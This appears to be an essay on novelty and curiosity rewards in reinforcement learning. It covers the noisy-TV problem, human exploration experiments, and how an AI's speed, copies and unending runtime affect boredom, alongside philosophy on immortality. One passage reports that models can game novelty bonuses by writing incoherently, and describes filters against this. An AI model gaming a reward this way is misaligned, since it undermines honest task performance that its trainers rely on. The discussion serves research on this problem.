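In a common form of training for language models, a model tries a mathematics problem several times, a checker compares each final answer with the known solution, and an algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. Models often settle early on a few familiar methods and stop trying others. To counter this, researchers have borrowed most of the rewards above. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists bonuses based on counts, RND, differences in meaning and the model's internal activity. In October 2026, *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* applied RND to several of a model's internal layers.

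With the coin-flip count bonus, Zhang and colleagues made modest gains, raising a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on six sets of mathematics problems from 40.5 to 42.2 per cent with one training algorithm, and from 42.2 to 44.9 with another. The effect on variety is clearest in the 2025 AIME, a hard American competition. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model solved 53 per cent at least once. Ordinary training with the first algorithm lowered this share to 50 per cent, while training with the bonus raised it to 60. On three of the other five sets, however, adding the bonus to the same algorithm slightly reduced the share.

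Dai and colleagues tested two bonuses that behave differently over time. One measures disagreement among several estimates of how well an answer will turn out. It fell steadily during training as the model met similar answers again and again, just as a count bonus would. The other is the average surprise of the answer's tokens to the model itself:

−(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(token)

Here *T* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave each one. Random text keeps this bonus high however long training lasts, so the bonus can persist as prediction error does. When the researchers kept the bonus's weight constant, the model's behaviour kept fluctuating and its average score was 48.2 per cent, the same as without any bonus. The score rose to 50.6 per cent when they kept the weight high early on and then cut it sharply.

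A model can also earn a novelty bonus without exploring anything useful. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that a model can raise its score on some novelty measures that take little compute by writing incoherently. Zhang and colleagues filter out meaningless repetition, irrelevant code and rare characters that the model might produce only to collect the bonus. Dai and colleagues cap the bonus at a fraction of the task reward, so that novelty can never turn the penalty for a wrong answer into a reward. *ExTra* (2026) rewards novelty only when the answer is correct.

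Details like these can change which column of the table a reward belongs in. Zhang and colleagues score each answer's novelty against other answers to the same problem, so the most unusual one earns something even after all of them have become familiar. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) gives a bonus for correct answers to which a frozen copy of the model, saved before this stage of training, assigns low probability. Because the copy never learns, the bonus need not fade, even without a source of randomness to sustain it.

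Some rewards for agents that search for information are narrower still. *CIGPO* (2026) describes one for models that read evidence over several turns, in which each turn earns the increase in the log-probability that a reference model gives to the known correct answer. If a document raises that probability from 10 to 40 per cent, the turn earns about 1.4. An interesting but irrelevant document earns nothing, so this reward gives the model no reason to seek novelty in general.

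The penalty in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) is the closest of these methods to boredom. An agent loses a fixed amount of reward whenever an action brings no new information, which in practice means that the observation exactly matches an earlier one. New observations bring no bonus. The penalty doesn't weaken with repetition, so the agent loses as much for checking an unchanged inbox the hundredth time as the second. Exact matching also makes the penalty easy to avoid, since a page that displays the current time would count as new whenever the clock changed.

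These results show that novelty bonuses can make training more effective, but they are little evidence of whether language models have a general novelty drive. The bonus is calculated only during training, so a drive could survive afterwards only as a habit that training had left in the model. Zhang and colleagues and Dai and colleagues looked for better answers to mathematics problems and database queries, and did not test what their models would do with spare time. Their models had four to eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. Zhang and colleagues also designed their method for self-contained problems, where only the model's own text changes, whereas an AI with email and laboratory equipment would face a far less predictable world.

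Training on task success alone doesn't necessarily teach agents to seek information either. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026), agents had to gather information over several turns before answering. Their rewards rose during training, but they did not gather more information. The paper attributes this partly to the agents' difficulty in using what they found. When an agent failed to update its beliefs on the answer to a good question, the question earned little extra reward, so training did little to reinforce asking good questions. When hand-written rules or a stronger model did the updating, asking informative questions was more closely related to final reward.

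## The noisy-TV problem in machines and in people

In the usual example of the noisy-TV problem, an agent rewarded for surprise gets stuck in front of a screen of static. Suppose a maze has a screen of 200 pixels on one wall, and each pixel is randomly black (0) or white (1) in every frame. The best prediction for each pixel is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so the distance between the predicted picture and the real one is √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. This distance is the agent's reward. At first the corridors produce errors just as large, and the agent explores them. As it learns to predict each corridor, the reward there falls to zero, while the reward from the screen stays at 7.07 per frame. The agent spends more and more time at the screen until it hardly leaves. Faster learning makes the problem worse, because the rewards from the corridors disappear sooner.

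Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, describe the agent's next observation as the sum of two parts:

*g*(*s*′, *a*) + *ε*

Here *g* is a fixed rule that the agent could learn, and *ε* is noise independent of that rule. More data would remove uncertainty about *g*, which is called *epistemic*, but not uncertainty about *ε*, which is called *aleatoric*. A curious agent can't tell from a large error alone whether it has not yet learned the rule or there is no rule to learn.

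### A television with a remote control

Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991, and the problem with randomness soon became apparent. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the first proposed solution was to reward decreases in prediction error over time instead of the error itself.

The best-known demonstration came much later, in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari games, with prediction error as their only reward. Although the agents weren't trained on game points, they scored more than a randomly acting agent in 70 to 75 per cent of the Atari games, depending on how they encoded the screen. They also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they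 could already predict.

The researchers then put a television in a three-dimensional maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. This drastically slowed the agent's progress towards the goal, though some agents still reached it. Burda and colleagues concluded that an agent that is itself the source of randomness can reward itself without making progress.

The remote control matters because it defeats one of the standard fixes. In that fix, a network learns to infer which action the agent took from the situations before and after it. This requires only the features of the scene that the agent's actions affect, so the network can ignore leaves blowing in the wind or static on a distant wall. The agent then earns a reward only for errors in predicting these features. But when the agent presses the button itself, the new picture is an effect of its action, so training encourages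 the network to represent it. Any AI that can run code has the equivalent of this remote control, because it can generate random numbers at any time.

Random network distillation, in which one network learns to match another's fixed output, also looked like a solution. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested it in a maze where the agent carried the television and could watch at any moment. Watching television still earned the highest intrinsic reward of the situations compared. The paper's own fix weakened the attraction but did not remove it. This fix was the only curiosity method tested that outperformed an agent with no intrinsic reward, and its advantage was moderate.

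### Rewarding improvement

The 1991 solution in effect rewards learning progress, which in principle stops when only noise is left, but a simple measure of progress can bring the problem back by rewarding the agent for memorising its latest observation. Suppose an agent predicts 0.5 for a fair coin and sees heads, which counts as 1, so its squared error is 0.25. It trains on that toss, moves its prediction to 0.6, and checks itself against the same toss. The error is now 0.16, so the agent receives a reward of 0.09, although it has learned nothing about the coin. If the next toss is tails, it can move back towards 0.5 and be rewarded again.

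Hou and colleagues avoid this with a method called learning progress monitoring (LPM). One network predicts the next observation and updates at regular intervals. Another network estimates how large an error the previous version of the first one would have made. The reward is

expected error of the previous version − error of the current version

with both errors on a logarithmic scale. In a half-learned corridor the current version does better than the previous one, so the reward is positive. In front of static, both versions do equally badly and the reward averages zero. The agent computes the current error before it trains on the observation, so it gains nothing by memorising the latest frame. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, this kind of reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. One of the assumptions is that the noise follows a bell curve, which real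 noise often doesn't.

In a simple test with handwritten digits, a picture of a 0 always led to the same picture, while a 1 led to a random picture of some other digit. LPM's rewards for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. A rival method that estimates the noise and subtracts it took about 400 steps, and for part of that time would have drawn an agent towards the random pictures. EDT, which rewards an agent for observations that differ from those in its memory, kept giving higher rewards for the random pictures throughout.

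LPM agents also explored a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. In one version, a wall showed random static, and LPM agents reached 1,434 places on average. In another, standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph, and they reached 1,340. Both figures were the highest of any method. Without noise, EDT came first with 1,276 places, and LPM's overall average implies that it reached about 1,269. LPM therefore explored more of the maze with noise than without, which is odd because noise should not help. Each figure averages only ten runs, so chance may account for part of the differences.

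Robustness to noise seems to reduce exploration when there is no noise. In MountainCar, a simulation of a car in a valley, the researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each method visited. Without noise, LPM visited 76.5 per cent of the cells, and four of its six rivals visited more. The best, which rewards disagreement among several predictive models, visited 91.2 per cent. The researchers then added an action that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. LPM fell to 67.0 per cent and the disagreement method to 61.0. The method that tracks the effects of the agent's own actions fell from 90.9 to 12.8 per cent, as expected from the remote-control problem. LPM's lead over the disagreement method is uncertain, because there were only five runs and LPM's results varied by about 15 points.

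LPM also had the highest score in four of six Atari settings. In *Space Invaders*, the method that did best without noise scored nothing with noise. In a long run of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very rare rewards, LPM's reward shrank as the agent exhausted the part of the game it knew, then jumped when the agent reached a new area after about 20 million steps.

### Subtracting the noise that will remain

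Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from a different aim, which is a model that is accurate everywhere the agent has been. Ideally, the agent would earn a reward at every step for the total fall in error across all its past observations. Calculating this directly becomes too expensive as the history grows, but most of the terms cancel. If the error on one observation falls from 10 to 8, then to 5 and then to 3, the successive improvements add up to 10 − 3. Without discounting, each visit therefore contributes

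error at the time of the visit − error at the end of training

The agent's final error can't be known in advance, so a small extra network, the critic, estimates it from the errors that remain just after each update. For the screen of static, the estimate should settle near 7.07 and the reward near zero. If the critic's estimate is too low, the reward stays high and the agent keeps returning, which gives the critic the data to correct its estimate. The older rewards are special cases of the formula. Setting the final error to zero gives a reward for surprise, and replacing it with the error after one update gives the version of learning progress that rewards memorising coin tosses.

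Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each showing a 200-pixel pattern. Each cell in the left half had a fixed pattern, which agents could learn. In the right half, the pixels were random at every visit. Agents started just inside the noisy half and took 35,000 steps. The main measure was their models' error in predicting the patterns in the learnable half. The table gives averages over five runs.

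| Reward | Final error in the learnable half | Share of last 5,000 steps spent there |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | About 0% |
| Random network distillation, from the pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Random network distillation, from the grid position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
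| Same reward, with the true noise level supplied | 1.74 | 95.3% |

Agents rewarded for prediction error spent nearly all their time in the noisy half, so they learned almost nothing about the learnable half. Random network distillation failed when its input was the pixels, because every noisy cell looked new at every visit. It succeeded with the grid position as input, since the same cells soon became familiar.

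The visit-count result is harder to explain. Bhaskara and Wang attribute it to the time these agents spent on noisy cells. But late in training, they spent less time there than the randomly moving agents did, and their models were still much worse than the random agents' models. The order of visits may matter too, since each model trained only on its latest observation and could have lost what it had learned earlier.

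Curiosity-Critic did not completely remove the attraction of noise. Its agents still spent 29 per cent of their last 5,000 steps in the noisy half, against about 5 per cent for agents given the true noise level. The test was also easy in some respects, because nothing blocked the way to the learnable half, which is why random movement did so well. The method has not been tested on camera images or in a large world, and the comparison left out LPM and methods that use several models.

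Curiosity-Critic, like a reward for learning progress, treats anything the model is too weak to learn as noise, because its critic estimates the error this particular model will be left with. Bhaskara and Wang see this as an efficient use of limited capacity, but it could also keep an agent away from subjects it might have learned with a better model.

### Fifty random pictures

Few people would watch static for long, and researchers have long believed that humans are not prone to the noisy-TV problem. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested people in a maze that was more like a TV with a remote control than a screen of static. They recruited 63 people through a Swiss university's website and analysed data from 57, excluding two who did not finish and four who took more than three times their group's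 average number of actions.

Participants saw one picture at a time with three discs below it, and clicking a disc brought up another picture. The pictures stood for 61 states, three of which were goals worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew what the goals were worth, but not how many states there were or how the states were connected.

Six of the states formed a path to the goals. At each of them, one disc led a step forward and another led to one of two trap states, whose only exit led back to the start of the path. The remaining 50 states served as the noisy TV. A disc at the fourth step of the path led to one of these 50 at random. From there, one disc always led back to the path, and the other two led to another of the 50 at random. To make sure every participant entered the random part at least once, the researchers assigned that route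 to whichever disc the participant clicked first at the fourth step.

Only one goal was reachable in practice, because the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in a hundred million. The reachable goal paid 2 francs for 21 of the participants, 3 francs for 19 and 4 francs for 17. Once people in the 4-franc group had found it, they knew there was no better goal. People in the 2-franc group knew that two better goals existed but could not tell that these were out of reach.

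The 2-franc group searched longest and spent the largest share of its time among the random pictures. Its searches did not become shorter over the four rounds after people first found the goal, and the data were 3.7 times as likely if there was no trend as if there was one. An ideal agent seeking information gain would have worked out that this part of the maze was random and spent less time there. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept exploring the random part, with nothing to gain. Their pay depended only on which goals they reached, so the detours took time but didn't reduce their earnings.

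Getting lost does not explain this behaviour. Afterwards, the researchers gave participants a sheet of pictures and asked them to draw the connections. For each link on the route from the traps to the last step before the goal, at least three-quarters of participants drew it correctly, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole route. The sheet also included one of the 50 random pictures and a picture from outside the maze. Twenty-eight per cent linked the random picture to the fourth step, and half of those had never gone directly from one to the other. Nobody linked the outside picture to that step. Many participants understood the maze well enough to infer a connection they had not seen.

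To find out what attracted people, Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four learning programs to participants' choices. All four included a reward for money. Three also had an intrinsic reward, one for novelty, one for surprise and one for information gain. The fourth had no intrinsic reward and explored only because its initial estimates of reward were high. The researchers fitted each program to two-thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The novelty-seeking program best explained most people's choices and came first in each of the three groups. The information-gain program came second overall. The novelty-seeking program predicted more than 40 per cent of clicks in the first round and more than 60 per cent in the fifth, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

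The definition of novelty explains why the random pictures kept their appeal. The program's reward for a state is

−log *p*(*s*)

where *p*(*s*) is roughly the share of all the person's visits so far that went to that state. If someone sees the 50 random pictures equally often, each one accounts for at most a fiftieth of her visits, however long she continues. With natural logarithms, its novelty therefore never falls below 3.9. A picture on the path that accounts for a tenth of her visits has a novelty of 2.3. Unlike a count bonus, this reward lasts for as long as there are many pictures to divide the visits among.

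This sort of novelty differs from surprise. *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who comes home to a kitchen without a fridge, knowing that it has gone for repair. The kitchen looks new to her, but it doesn't surprise her. The paper reports an earlier experiment in which 12 people searched a smaller maze with no random part. Novelty again explained their exploration better than surprise or uncertainty. It was also a good guide in that maze, because people kept falling into traps near the start, which left the pictures closest to the goal the least familiar. They found the goal after 118 clicks on average, while random clicking would have taken about 10,000. The 2025 maze shows how the same habit affects people's search when part of the maze can supply unfamiliar pictures indefinitely.

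Modirshanechi and colleagues say their programs, which have up to 27 adjustable settings, summarise thousands of choices but may not match what happens in people's minds. They accept that it made economic sense for the 2-franc group to go on searching, and object only to how much of the search went into the random part. They did not vary how much time or effort exploring took, which could change how long people explore. They note that clicking through pictures is more like changing channels or scrolling through videos on social media than watching static. The 4-franc group provides the clearest evidence that people seek novelty for its own sake, but it was the smallest group, and only some of its members behaved this way. The researchers did not ask whether anyone was bored.

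### Leaving when learning stops

Another experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) had 55 people play an online game with three cartoon characters that hid behind a hedge. Players chose a character, guessed where it would reappear and then saw where it did. They could switch characters at any time and earned nothing for correct guesses. One character's hiding places were scattered widely around a spot that stayed the same for long periods. Another hid close to a spot that changed often. The third was in between on both counts.

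The noisy character was the closest equivalent to the noisy television, but people did not get stuck on it. They improved at finding the other two characters but not this one, and they liked it least. A drop in learning progress made people more likely to leave a character. Progress was measured as the fall in error from one turn to the next, and when it was one standard deviation higher, the odds of switching were about 12 per cent lower. The character's novelty had no statistically significant effect on when people left.

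When people chose where to go next, novelty mattered more than expected learning progress. A one-standard-deviation increase in novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by about 2.4, compared with about 1.3 for expected learning progress. The effect of novelty weakened as the game went on. Poli and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which adults chose freely among 64 games. The adults tended to prefer new games, and their reports of their own progress did not predict their choices, though people may judge their own progress badly.

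The two mazes and the hedge game differ in ways that could explain much of the disagreement. The noisy character appeared in unpredictable places, but it was always the same character, so its novelty wore off and there was little left to hold anyone's attention. In the 2025 maze, each click in the random part brought up a picture that the participant had rarely or never seen. The hedge game also showed players their error after every guess, so they could easily tell when they had stopped improving. People in the maze never had to make a prediction and had little reason to track how well they could predict. Many of them were also hoping for a larger reward, whereas the hedge game offered none.

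*Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) suggests that novelty or surprise might drive curiosity over very short periods, while learning progress could have more influence over longer ones, since people need several attempts to notice whether they are improving. But novelty's influence may have weakened in the hedge game only because three characters soon become familiar.

People probably use both signals, leaving an activity when their progress falls and choosing the next one largely for its novelty. This worked well in the hedge game because the next thing was usually learnable, but in the maze, a person who gave up on one random picture could go straight to another. An experiment could test this explanation by giving the noisy character a new costume each time it appeared. If novelty holds people's attention, they should stay with the character longer, even though its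 hiding places would be no easier to learn.

### What a copy of the human drive would import

A machine with a faithful copy of this drive would probably ignore plain static but could still get stuck on an endless supply of new things. Suppose the AI waiting for its researcher has already found a laboratory that meets all her requirements. It could spend the night reading other laboratories' catalogues because every page would be new to it. It might give up on one catalogue when its learning progress dropped, but it would then move to the next because that one would be new.

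The copy would also share people's sensitivity to hope. People explored the random part more when they believed that a better reward existed, and the 2-franc group kept this up even though every search failed. The 4-franc group had no reason to hope for more, because they were told the highest prize in advance. An AI at work would seldom have such a guarantee, because there might always be a cheaper laboratory or a better test. Even a guarantee might not stop the search entirely, since some of the 4-franc group kept exploring.

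A designer can copy only part of the human drive. Hou and colleagues were inspired by evidence that people monitor their own learning progress, and LPM rewards only that progress, not rarity. A machine built this way could be harder than a person to distract in noisy surroundings. MountainCar suggests that it might also explore less than other curious machines when there is no noise to avoid, so a designer who expected a predictable world might choose a different reward and accept the risk of distraction.

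## What speed, tirelessness, copying and an unending life change

The formulas for novelty rewards all use visits, steps and errors rather than hours or days, so an AI that gets through more steps in a day reaches the same stages of interest and boredom sooner. A tireless AI also works without breaks. Copies can share their experience or keep it separate, and an agent that does not age may have longer to benefit from what it discovers.

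### Clock time and thinking time

The *speed-up factor*, *k*, is the number of hours of thought an AI does in one hour of clock time. A person has a *k* of 1. The AI waiting for its researcher has a *k* of 100, so it does about 16.7 hours of thought in ten minutes. How bored it gets depends on whether its boredom signal counts steps of thought or clock time. Suppose a designer wants it to try something else after an hour of sameness. It will start looking for a change after 36 seconds of clock time if the signal counts steps of thought, but only after 100 hours of thought on an unchanged screen if the signal counts clock time.

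Running faster also changes where an agent finds novelty, because it speeds up the agent's own inventions but not the news it gets from people and laboratories. Suppose a person receives four new messages an hour and invents one new puzzle an hour, so 80 per cent of her novelty comes from outside. An AI with a *k* of 100 that invented one puzzle in each hour of its own thinking would receive only one message in every 25 such hours, so about 4 per cent of its novelty would come from outside.

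Discounting can make slow events even less attractive. Suppose the AI values a reward 1 per cent less for each hour of thought before it arrives. At human speed, the result of a chemical test that takes a day would keep 79 per cent of its value. At a *k* of 100, the result arrives after 2,400 hours of thought and keeps less than a ten-billionth of its value, so the AI would have almost no reason to start the test. A designer could avoid this by making the AI discount by clock time rather than thinking time.

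A fast agent also runs out of novelty quickly in a fixed world. The agent that explored 10,000 situations needed a million steps for its count bonus to fall to a tenth of its starting value. That takes about 28 hours at ten steps a second and about 17 minutes at a thousand. The next tenfold drop comes at 100 million steps in total, which takes 116 days at the lower speed and 28 hours at the higher one. These times assume that every step is a computation. If each step were a one-hour laboratory test and the agent ran the tests one after another, a million of them would take 114 years however fast it thought.

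In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a "speed superintelligence", which can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. For example, a computer simulation of a human brain running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A ten-minute wait would feel like 69 days. Physical events would seem very slow to such a mind, so Bostrom expects it to prefer working with digital objects.

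In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy of emulations, which are copies of human minds run on computers. A typical worker runs at about a thousand times human speed. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to rise roughly in line with its speed, so buyers could choose how much speed to pay for based on the work. Because emulations copy human minds, they would presumably get bored as humans do. An AI trained from scratch might run just as fast without getting bored.

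### Skipping the wait

A person waiting ten minutes for a reply has to live through them, but an operator can save an AI's state, stop the program and restart it when the reply arrives. The AI then goes straight from sending the question to reading the answer. An ordinary chatbot already works much like this, since it computes a reply when a message comes in and does nothing between messages. The researcher's AI has 800 hours to fill overnight only because somebody has left it running, and whoever pays for the computing has a good reason to stop it.

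Pausing an AI prevents boredom only if its boredom signal stops too. A signal based on computing steps would stay the same during a pause, but one based on clock time would jump when the AI resumed. After an eight-hour pause, the AI would register eight hours of monotony during which it had not been thinking, unless the designer subtracted the pause.

An AI that could pause itself might use the pause to satisfy its novelty drive. If it gets a reward for novelty at each step and discounts future reward by the step, sleeping until the next message brings it something new at the very next step. Writing to strangers takes effort and then means more waiting. But inventing puzzles could still bring more reward than sleeping, because the AI could collect that reward first and read the message afterwards. If an operator needs the AI awake, for example to watch an experiment that could overheat, it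 could run more slowly instead. At a hundredth of its usual speed, the night would give it eight hours of thought.

### When nothing forces a break

Tirelessness adds little thinking time compared with speed. A person who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for two-thirds of the day, so an agent that never sleeps has 50% more waking time. If it also thinks 100 times faster than a person (*k* = 100), it gets 150 times as much thinking time.

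The lack of interruptions probably matters more. A human employee working eight hours a day would need 100 working days, or twenty weeks, to spend 800 hours on a side project. They would go home a hundred times, and colleagues would have many chances to ask what the project was for. The AI could begin and finish the same project between two conversations with the researcher. Exhaustion eventually makes a person stop playing a slot machine, but an AI caught by an endless source of new pictures has no such limit. Its designer would have to set one, such as a maximum number of steps per task or a fixed budget.

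Breaks also restore people's interest. In *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, Gorman gives the example of a favourite film that seems to have nothing left to offer by the fifth viewing in a row, but is enjoyable again a few months later. Gorman suggests that repeating something in the same way causes a kind of tunnel vision, so that people temporarily fail to notice what else there is to appreciate. If so, a person who never took breaks might tire of things that still had plenty to offer.

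An agent recovers its interest after a break only if its novelty reward grows back, as the Dyna-Q+ bonus does. Even then, the agent can do something else while the reward for one activity grows back, so it needs variety more than rest. If a faster agent takes a hundred times as many steps overnight, a bonus that rises with the square root of the steps since the last visit will be ten times as large by morning.

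### Copies that share what they know

Suppose an operator runs 100 copies of the agent that explored 10,000 situations. If each copy takes a million steps and they pool their counts, the group meets each situation 10,000 times. The bonus falls to a hundredth of its starting value, compared with a tenth for a single agent that takes a million steps. Each copy needs only 10,000 steps to bring the bonus down to a tenth, which takes 17 minutes at ten steps a second. A single agent working a hundred times as fast would take the same time.

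This works only if the copies update one another often. If they exchange counts once an hour and each has a *k* of 100, every copy does 100 hours of thinking between updates. All of them could open the same unfamiliar folder in that time, and each would get the full bonus for it.

Copies that keep separate counts can each find the same world new, but how new it seems depends on how much the agent had explored when it was saved. A copy of an agent that has already explored everything inherits its counts and is just as bored. Hanson describes emulations that make short-lived copies of themselves for jobs lasting a few hours. An operator could similarly save an AI before it has seen the folders and start every shift from that backup.

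Copies that count their visits separately also collect far more reward for the same discoveries. If the bonuses for successive visits to a situation are *b*, *b*/√2, *b*/√3 and so on, an agent that visits it 100 times collects about 18.6*b*. A hundred copies that each do this collect about 1,860*b* in total. If they pool their counts, the same 10,000 visits yield about 199*b*. A designer who rewarded the group for its total novelty would give it more than nine times as much reward for keeping its members ignorant of one another's discoveries. That would be a mistake if the aim was knowledge, because a copy can read what another has found. This is one reason some people doubt that copies need curiosity at all.

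Erasing memory has the same effect as starting from an early backup. If an operator wipes the AI's counts every morning, yesterday's folders earn the full bonus again, and the AI can spend each day rediscovering the same things. The same is true of an assistant that keeps no record of earlier conversations, even if nobody has thought about boredom. It may bore its users by asking the same questions every day without being able to notice the repetition.

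### More time to use what it finds

The longer an AI has left to run, the more use it can get from what it learns. Suppose that trying a new method uses up 10 units of output and has an even chance of raising the AI's daily output by 0.1 units. The average gain is 0.05 units a day, so the trial is worthwhile only if the AI has more than 200 days left. On average, it would lose 5 units with 100 days left and gain more than 170 with ten years left.

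An agent that does not age can still have a short future. If there is a 1 per cent chance each day that its operator will replace it, it has about 100 days left on average, however old it is, and the trial isn't worthwhile. An agent certain to run for ever would also skip the trial if it valued each day's results 1 per cent less than the previous day's. The trial is worthwhile only if the agent discounts by less than half a per cent a day.

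Speed can make exploration worthwhile sooner. If the method adds 0.1 units for every 24 hours of thinking, rather than every calendar day, an AI with a *k* of 100 makes up the initial loss in only two calendar days. A fast AI with weeks left might therefore have as much reason to explore as a slow one with years.

This calculation treats knowledge as a means to better results. A count bonus doesn't depend on how much time remains, so opening a new folder earns the AI as much on its last day as on its first. People's appetite for novelty usually declines with age, but an AI's would not unless its designer scheduled the decline, as Dai and colleagues did for their novelty bonus.

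### Williams's case against living for ever

Since Bernard Williams published "The Makropulos Case" in 1973, philosophers have argued over whether interest could last through an endless life. He took the title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who takes an elixir that keeps her at age 42. After 300 years she is bored, cold and indifferent to everything, and she stops taking the elixir and dies. Williams thought that anyone who kept the same character would eventually make the same choice.

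His argument relies on what he called *categorical desires*, which give a person a reason to go on living. Wanting to finish a novel might be one, but wanting food or shelter usually isn't, because people want these things on the assumption that they will be alive anyway. Tanyi and Karlander (2013), in *Immortal Curiosity*, present the argument as a dilemma. If an immortal's character stays the same, only certain kinds of experience can matter to her, and she will eventually have had them all. If her character keeps changing, she will always have new desires, but they will be unconnected to anything she cares about now, so she has no reason to look forward to satisfying them.

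Tanyi and Karlander think the second half of Williams's dilemma is about his requirement that a future life connect with the aims that make someone want to survive now. Some readers take it to mean that a person whose character changes enough is no longer the same person, but Williams accepted that having the same body was enough to be the same person. Tanyi and Karlander compare the problem to Saul's conversion on the road to Damascus. Before it, the prospect of becoming a devout Christian would have given Saul no reason to go on living.

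A machine could easily fit the first half of the dilemma, as an agent with a count bonus and no other goals does once it has exhausted a fixed set of folders. But Williams also thought that satisfied categorical desires would disappear over an infinite life, which is a claim about people. If a designer rewards an AI for each correct answer, the ten-millionth brings the same reward as the first, so the AI still has a reason to continue even if it has lost interest in novelty.

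### Changing a little at a time

An immortal could avoid the dilemma by changing gradually. Tanyi and Karlander distinguish between choosing immortality once and for all and repeatedly choosing to live a little longer. In the second case, a person might always find something appealing in the next stretch of life, even if her character eventually became one her original self would have found alien.

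Tanyi and Karlander reply on Williams's behalf that people can't change without limit. Williams believed that certain choices are necessary for a person, in that she could not bring herself to act otherwise, and that these limits are part of her character. The reply is fairly weak even when applied to humans, because nobody knows how rigid such limits are. Tanyi and Karlander accept that a religious conversion might remove these limits, but say it would also break the connection with the earlier character.

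The limits would be weaker still for an AI, because its developer can retrain it, and retraining can alter everything about it, including what it refuses to do. But a gradual change of interests that would save a human immortal from boredom might be a serious problem for the people who rely on the AI. For example, a researcher who wants help with chemical tests gains nothing if her AI avoids boredom by becoming interested in architecture instead.

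Behrendt (2022), in *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be*, points to another danger that Williams mentioned only briefly. An immortal with a fixed character could suffer from too much change, as the things she values disappear and unfamiliar ones replace them. Older people's complaints about language or new music are a mild form of this. Unlike boredom, which sets in when someone has exhausted her desires, this alienation affects someone who still has them and withdraws to protect them.

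Speed should make that kind of alienation rarer per year of the AI's subjective time. At a *k* of 100, a change in the language that took 20 years would take 2,000 subjective years. An AI that ran continuously would have far more trouble with sameness than with change, though one that its operator switched on for an hour a year might have more trouble with change.

### Pleasures that can be repeated

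John Martin Fischer, one of Williams's best-known critics, argues that some pleasures could make an endless life worth living because people can enjoy them again and again. Good food, music and sex do not permanently lose their appeal through repetition, provided that people space them out. Someone who has drunk water every day for sixty years still enjoys it when she is thirsty.

Gorman doubts that such pleasures would be enough for billions of years. People get bored when they lack activities that seem interesting and worthwhile, and this boredom can spoil a pleasant meal. Tanyi and Karlander object that a future full of pleasure need not be connected to a person's present character, so it fails Williams's second condition. Gorman's objection is more convincing, because many people look forward to pleasures that have little to do with their deepest projects.

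Repeatable pleasure is easy to arrange in a machine. People enjoy water again each time they get thirsty, because the body keeps losing water. A designer can imitate this with a reward that recovers over time, or write one that never shrinks with repetition.

### Two kinds of boredom

Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa used psychological research to answer Williams in a 2009 paper, "Immortality Without Boredom". According to Tanyi and Karlander, they separate *situational boredom*, the tedium of repeating a particular experience, from *habitual boredom*, a general loss of interest in life's projects. Repetition causes the situational kind, but the withdrawal and alienation Williams describes belong to the habitual kind, and he gives no good reason to think one leads to the other. An immortal might often be bored with particular things and still have a meaningful life.

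Boredom proneness correlates only moderately with momentary boredom, which gives this distinction some support. Tanyi and Karlander reply that Williams treated boredom as a reaction to an impoverished life, a little like perceiving that there was nothing left in it, and that the feeling itself was never the main issue. Showing that the feeling would be mild or temporary therefore does not show that the life would be worthwhile. This reply defends Williams's conclusion but makes the psychology of boredom much less relevant to it.

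The distinction between situational and habitual boredom applies quite well to machines. An AI can have a signal that rises during one dull task and falls when it switches to another, which is situational boredom in the functional sense. Habitual boredom would require it to lose interest in all its activities, and a designer could prevent that by giving it a lasting task reward.

Elpidorou also answered Williams, in 2021. In Post45's *Bored As Hell*, James Danckert, a psychologist who studies boredom, summarises Elpidorou's argument that feelings of boredom are brief signals that a person wants to engage with the world, and that someone who still wants this has not run out of desires. Danckert objects that wanting to engage isn't enough for a person to know what to do. An AI shut in with one unchanging screen illustrates his point, because its boredom signal could stay high indefinitely with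 nothing available to lower it.

Danckert is pessimistic for a different reason: people value activities partly because choosing one means giving up another, and he argues that with unlimited time nothing would be at stake in the choice. On this view, someone who planned to master every musical instrument would have no real reason to start with any particular one. But spending five years on the cello still delays the violin by five years, which matters to anyone who wants to play the violin sooner. An agent that discounts later rewards always has a reason to do the best thing first, and an AI that works for a mortal researcher also has to meet her deadlines.

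### Curiosity that never finishes

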